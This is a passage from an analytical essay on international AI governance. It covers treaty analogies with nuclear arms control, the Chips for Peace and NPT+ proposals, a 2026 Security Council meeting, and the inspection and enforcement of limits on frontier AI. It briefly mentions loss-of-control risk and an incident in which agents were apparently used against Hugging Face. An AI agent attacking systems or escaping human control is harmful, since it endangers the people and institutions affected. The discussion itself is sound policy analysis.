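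The number of countries involved explains little of the difference in what these texts require. The EU Act behind the code covers 27 countries, while six states signed the Paris Call at the start. No single EU government could have blocked the Act, because member states can adopt such laws by qualified majority. The Council of Europe also drafts law, but it had to persuade each sovereign state to join, and its text ended up much closer to a declaration. The number of countries still matters, because a law-making body like the EU is hard to extend to countries that have not already agreed to be outvoted.

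### General texts that led to rules

Defenders of general texts say that governments need a common vocabulary before they can write rules, and that declarations later become law. The ozone treaties developed this way, and there are a few partial examples in AI.

The OECD's 2019 principles are not binding, but governments later based the definitions of an AI system in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on the OECD's own definition, as revised in 2023. A shared definition imposes no obligations, but it makes it easier for a company to follow both texts.

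The Seoul promise on safety frameworks has gone further. In September 2025 California began to turn it into a legal duty, with a law that requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU code includes a similar commitment. The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for these changes, since some companies already had frameworks in 2023 and a Californian senator had proposed mandatory safety plans in February 2024, three months before the summit.

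Bletchley's effects are harder to trace. Nearly 30 governments agreed there to set up a scientific network, The Logic reported, and an international report on AI safety followed. In 2024 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* announced cooperation between the two countries' AI safety institutes that "builds on the Bletchley Declaration". The two governments renewed the partnership in October 2026 and planned compatible standards and regular exchanges on frontier models. But they were still "exploring" coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026). As close allies, they might well have cooperated without the declaration.

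Governments have also moved from a specific promise to a general one. At Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would develop proposals on thresholds for severe AI risk before the next summit. The main statement from that summit, held in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds. The Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) lists 58 states as signatories, including China, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories committed to AI that is, among other things, open, inclusive, ethical and safe.

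Britain refused to sign the Paris statement on AI, partly because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance", according to NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris*. The vague wording had brought in dozens of countries, but it helped to put off Britain, one of the few with a strong institute for testing frontier models.

In the more successful cases, a body with authority took up the general idea, as the UN General Assembly did in creating the Panel and the legislature did in California. The Paris Call depends on national authorities and the network of institutes to do the same. France also plans to return to the G7 in December 2026 with its proposal for a group to test models and share incident reports. This group would carry out the Call's promises on evaluation and early warning.

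## Whether the leading AI states would join, and who would enforce the rules

France can revive its G7 proposal only if the United States drops its objection, and China is not in the G7. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, so an agreement that limits frontier AI would achieve little without them. Rival powers have accepted limits on a dangerous technology before. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. But they took until 1968, more than twenty years after Hiroshima, to agree on who could have the bomb. They also limited other countries' arsenals before their own.

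### When the superpowers accepted nuclear limits

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the delay by what each side stood to lose. The Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan of 1946 as a way to preserve American dominance, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty served both superpowers once each could destroy the other. In Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means and see a benefit in mutual restraint.

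This explanation fits the two superpowers better than it fits China. China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the treaty would have let it keep its weapons, but it did not join until 1992. France also waited until 1992. A country still catching up may refuse even a treaty that gives it special rights.

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required very little of the superpowers, because it restrained everyone else. They did not agree to limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States. If AI follows the same course, the United States and China will find it much easier to keep dangerous systems from other countries and private groups than to restrain their own companies.

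But waiting for China to catch up would be risky. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz also reviews, modelled a technology race with features of both arms races and patent races, and found it particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. Companies may therefore cut the most corners when power is balanced enough to make a treaty acceptable.

### How Washington and Beijing see AI

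President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States led China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and dismissed warnings that AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. A government that believes this has little reason to accept limits while it is ahead. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, wrote that even Xi Jinping's position differed from Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is".

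China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to pursue "digital hegemony", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports. The Soviet Union made much the same complaint about the Baruch Plan. China would probably resist any oversight that left the United States permanently ahead. Nobody can tell how much oversight it would accept, because as long as Washington rejects UN oversight, China can support it without being bound by it.

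Both governments seem to fear accidents, since they agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. Yet neither has acted as if its own AI programme were as dangerous as falling behind. The Hugging Face break-in harmed an American company, but no AI incident has yet put the two leaders through anything comparable to the Cuban missile crisis.

The leading AI states might cooperate on safety methods before they agree on limits. Jeffrey Ding (2024) studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and sometimes failed to. Hatz reports that Ding found sharing complex technologies requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side may reveal sensitive information. Advice on how to isolate an AI agent during a test would reveal less than help with training a safer model, so it would be easier to start with.

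### Two bargains that offer something in return

Governments that do not fear AI enough to accept limits might still accept them in exchange for other benefits. The American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe named his proposal, Chips for Peace (2024), after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of AI broadly, and limiting non-members' access to essential inputs, above all advanced chips.

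Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) call their proposal NPT+, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would limit the spread of the most dangerous AI, set norms for how the states that have it may use it, and share benefits with states that don't have it. They also revive the 1946 idea of international control over the dangerous activities themselves, but Hatz notes that they acknowledge this would reduce states' sovereignty and has no modern precedent.

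Neither proposal is a finished treaty, but their main terms imply roughly this exchange:

| Party | Chips for Peace | NPT+ |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI states | Give up some chip sales and some freedom for their companies. Outsiders can no longer undercut their rules with the same chips | Accept norms on their own use of AI and share benefits. Fewer rivals acquire dangerous systems |
| Other members | Adopt the safety rules and help restrict supply. They get chips and a share of the benefits | Forgo the most dangerous AI. They get civil uses and some assurance about how the leaders will behave |
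| Countries outside | Keep their freedom but lose access to chips | Keep their freedom but lose the shared benefits |

Chips for Peace could fail at its first commitment, which would require the United States to regulate its own developers. The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for chips and AI. At the group's summit in June 2026, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States is therefore building a supply-chain group without the safety rules that O'Keefe wants such a group to have.

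Chips are also a poor inducement for China. American export controls already deny it the best ones, so it already goes without much of what it would lose by staying out, and the offer will lose value as Chinese factories improve. Belfield's plan for an allied AI project has the same problem, since it leaves agreements with adversaries to the last of five phases, when they may no longer need what the allies offer. Smaller members would worry about relying on American export policy, which changed at three days' notice in November 2026.

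NPT+ would need a way to decide which states may have the most dangerous AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a simple test, whether a state had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. AI has no comparable event, and more countries can train a given model every year as training becomes cheaper. France or South Korea would be unlikely to agree to stop at whatever level of AI they had reached when the treaty was signed.

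Norms on how AI is used are also hard to check. An inspector might confirm that an officer approved every strike, but not that the officer did more than accept what the software proposed. A state that receives AI models as its share of the benefits could adapt them for purposes the treaty forbids.

### The charge of haves and have-nots

Such bargains depend on a club of advanced states. Hatz, citing Emery-Xu and colleagues, notes that the bargains risk deepening global inequality, and critics have long said the same of the nuclear treaty. In September 2026, Fu Cong told the Security Council that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game".

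Exclusion can also make countries less safe. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and that the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). He thought the unequal distribution of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between powerful states and the rest, was more dangerous than the AI itself, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). If a club keeps its best models from outsiders and attackers steal one, hospitals and banks in the excluded countries may be less able to defend themselves.

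The charge is more serious for NPT+ than for Chips for Peace. Any country could join Chips for Peace on equal terms by adopting its rules, whereas NPT+ asks some members to forgo what others keep. Equal terms would not give a poor country a frontier laboratory, but countries without one already depend on American and Chinese companies. A bargain could improve their position if it promised fixed amounts of computing power by fixed dates. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not specify how much help members would receive or set a date for disarmament, and its members have argued about both ever since.

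### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France called the meeting while it held the Council's monthly presidency. The Council first discussed AI in 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged there because AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. Another reason, which a European diplomat gave in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, was that interacting algorithms might one day start a war.

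Besides governments, the Council heard from a scientist and three company heads:

- Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)).
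- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted accountable governments to shape standards on capabilities, risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting.
- Delangue asked for more openness across the industry.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and called for an international framework. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said technology leaders themselves were admitting that they could not be left to prevent a catastrophe alone.

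Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted governments to build up their own expertise and share good practice, without a global regulator. Limited understanding of AI is a good reason to delay detailed rules, but also a reason to give independent experts access to the models. IPS Journal suggests first deciding what an international body needs to do, then giving it the expertise and budget to do it.

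Fu Cong asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and opposed exclusive "small circles" of countries, according to Xinhua.

The meeting was a briefing, and published accounts mention no resolution or joint statement. IPS Journal criticises the Council for not considering the Norwegian-Finnish proposal for an international institution. The incident channel that the US and China announced two days later came from their own talks, which had begun before the meeting. Sada El-Balad reports that in November the Council held an open debate on settling conflicts in an age of rapid technological change, where China repeated its support for the UN as the main channel.

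### What the veto would protect

France could hold its meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions such as the agenda, which need only nine of the Council's fifteen votes. Sanctions and the use of force also need nine votes, but any permanent member can block them. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so the United States or China could veto measures against itself.

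The UN Security Council veto would weaken AI enforcement more than it has weakened nuclear enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the five permanent members to keep their nuclear weapons, so the Council has mostly dealt with violations by other countries, and it imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea. An AI treaty would mainly have to restrain companies in the United States and China. If the treaty relied on the Council, it could punish a country such as Brazil for a forbidden training run, but the United States and China, where such a run is most likely, could veto any penalties against themselves.

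Even action against a third country needs agreement among the great powers. In the month of the AI meeting, Council members could not adopt a formal programme of work because China and Russia objected to a briefing on the sanctions committee for Iran (Sada El-Balad). Similar disputes had blocked the programmes for March and June. The Council might still act against a small state or an armed group whose AI alarmed all five permanent members.

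Treaty drafters can keep the veto out of a new agency, as the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute does for challenge inspections, but they cannot remove it from the Security Council, because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter.

### Whether knowledge is enough

Miles Brundage supports an "IAEA for AI" and thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. But he argues, citing the bombing of Iran, that such an agency would not be enough to prevent a crisis. Inspectors can find out what a country is doing, but other governments must still decide how to respond when it refuses to follow the rules. Inspections also help little if members can agree only on rules for the most extreme dangers.

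Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. He expects similar doubts about AI. Inspectors could probably track the ten largest data centres but would find it much harder to track the largest hundred or thousand. They might also fail to notice that a company had disabled an important safety feature because it was slowing automated research.

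AI could also leave governments far less time to respond to a violation than nuclear agreements do. The 2015 agreement kept Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb, and the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month, so governments would have had around eleven months to respond. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 100,000 of them complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Monthly inspections might discover the run only when the model was finished, while weekly inspections would leave about three weeks to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes could take only hours or even seconds, and suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might one day help inspectors keep up.

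Inspection can still be useful. North Korea's samples gave the United States time to negotiate a freeze that lasted eight years, and Brundage thinks it plausible that the crisis over Iran would not have happened if the 2015 agreement had survived. Governments that know little about a rival's programme tend to plan for the worst, and reliable reports can reassure them as well as alarm them. Inspectors' reports could help an attacker choose targets, as Iran fears, but satellites can already find the largest data centres.

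Early knowledge is most useful to a government that can act on it without going to war. An extra three weeks will not help much if the government can only protest or bomb.

### Penalties without the Council

States can impose penalties on their own if a domestic agency has the power to apply them. IPS Journal points out that the Basel Committee on bank supervision works because its members are officials with similar responsibilities. Only a few countries have an AI ministry, and those ministries cannot investigate or punish companies. Customs and export-control offices can, which is one reason so many proposals rely on trade.

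Refusing trade, as under the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues, would hurt a small exporter far more than the United States. China can threaten the United States more effectively by withholding particular materials. It restricted rare earth exports in October 2025, and within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which Washington suspended an extension of its own export controls that had taken effect in late September. Each government can evidently make the other reconsider without a UN vote. But they used this power in a trade dispute, and if one threatened to cut off essential materials over AI safety, the other might bargain about tariffs instead.

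Stopping the supply of chips works slowly, because a country keeps those it already has and can go on using them for a training run that is under way. The owner of a foreign data centre can end a country's access to computing power within minutes. Withdrawing that access is therefore a better penalty than stopping chip sales, but the same risk makes rented computing power less attractive as a benefit, and a cautious government would ask for chips on its own soil.

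Members could also withdraw other benefits, as the IAEA can withdraw technical help. They could cancel training courses or access to a model hosted on someone else's servers, but they could not take back a model that a country has downloaded. The threat would have little effect on the United States or China, which would supply most of the benefits.

Each of these two countries would fear most that the other might resume development. The American-Soviet missile treaty of 1987 relied mainly on this kind of threat. The threat requires no outside court or council, and it deters best when inspectors detect cheating before the cheat has gained a long lead. It has a drawback peculiar to agreements meant to prevent loss of control, because carrying it out could mean answering one dangerous training run with a second.

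Scher and colleagues rely instead on the penalties in their draft, which range from sanctions to disrupting a forbidden project. They expect a coalition led by the United States and China to be strong enough to stop anyone else. They have no comparable answer if one of the leaders cheats, because sabotaging an American or Chinese data centre would mean attacking a nuclear power. Few governments would take that risk over a training run if their inspectors could only guess at its purpose.
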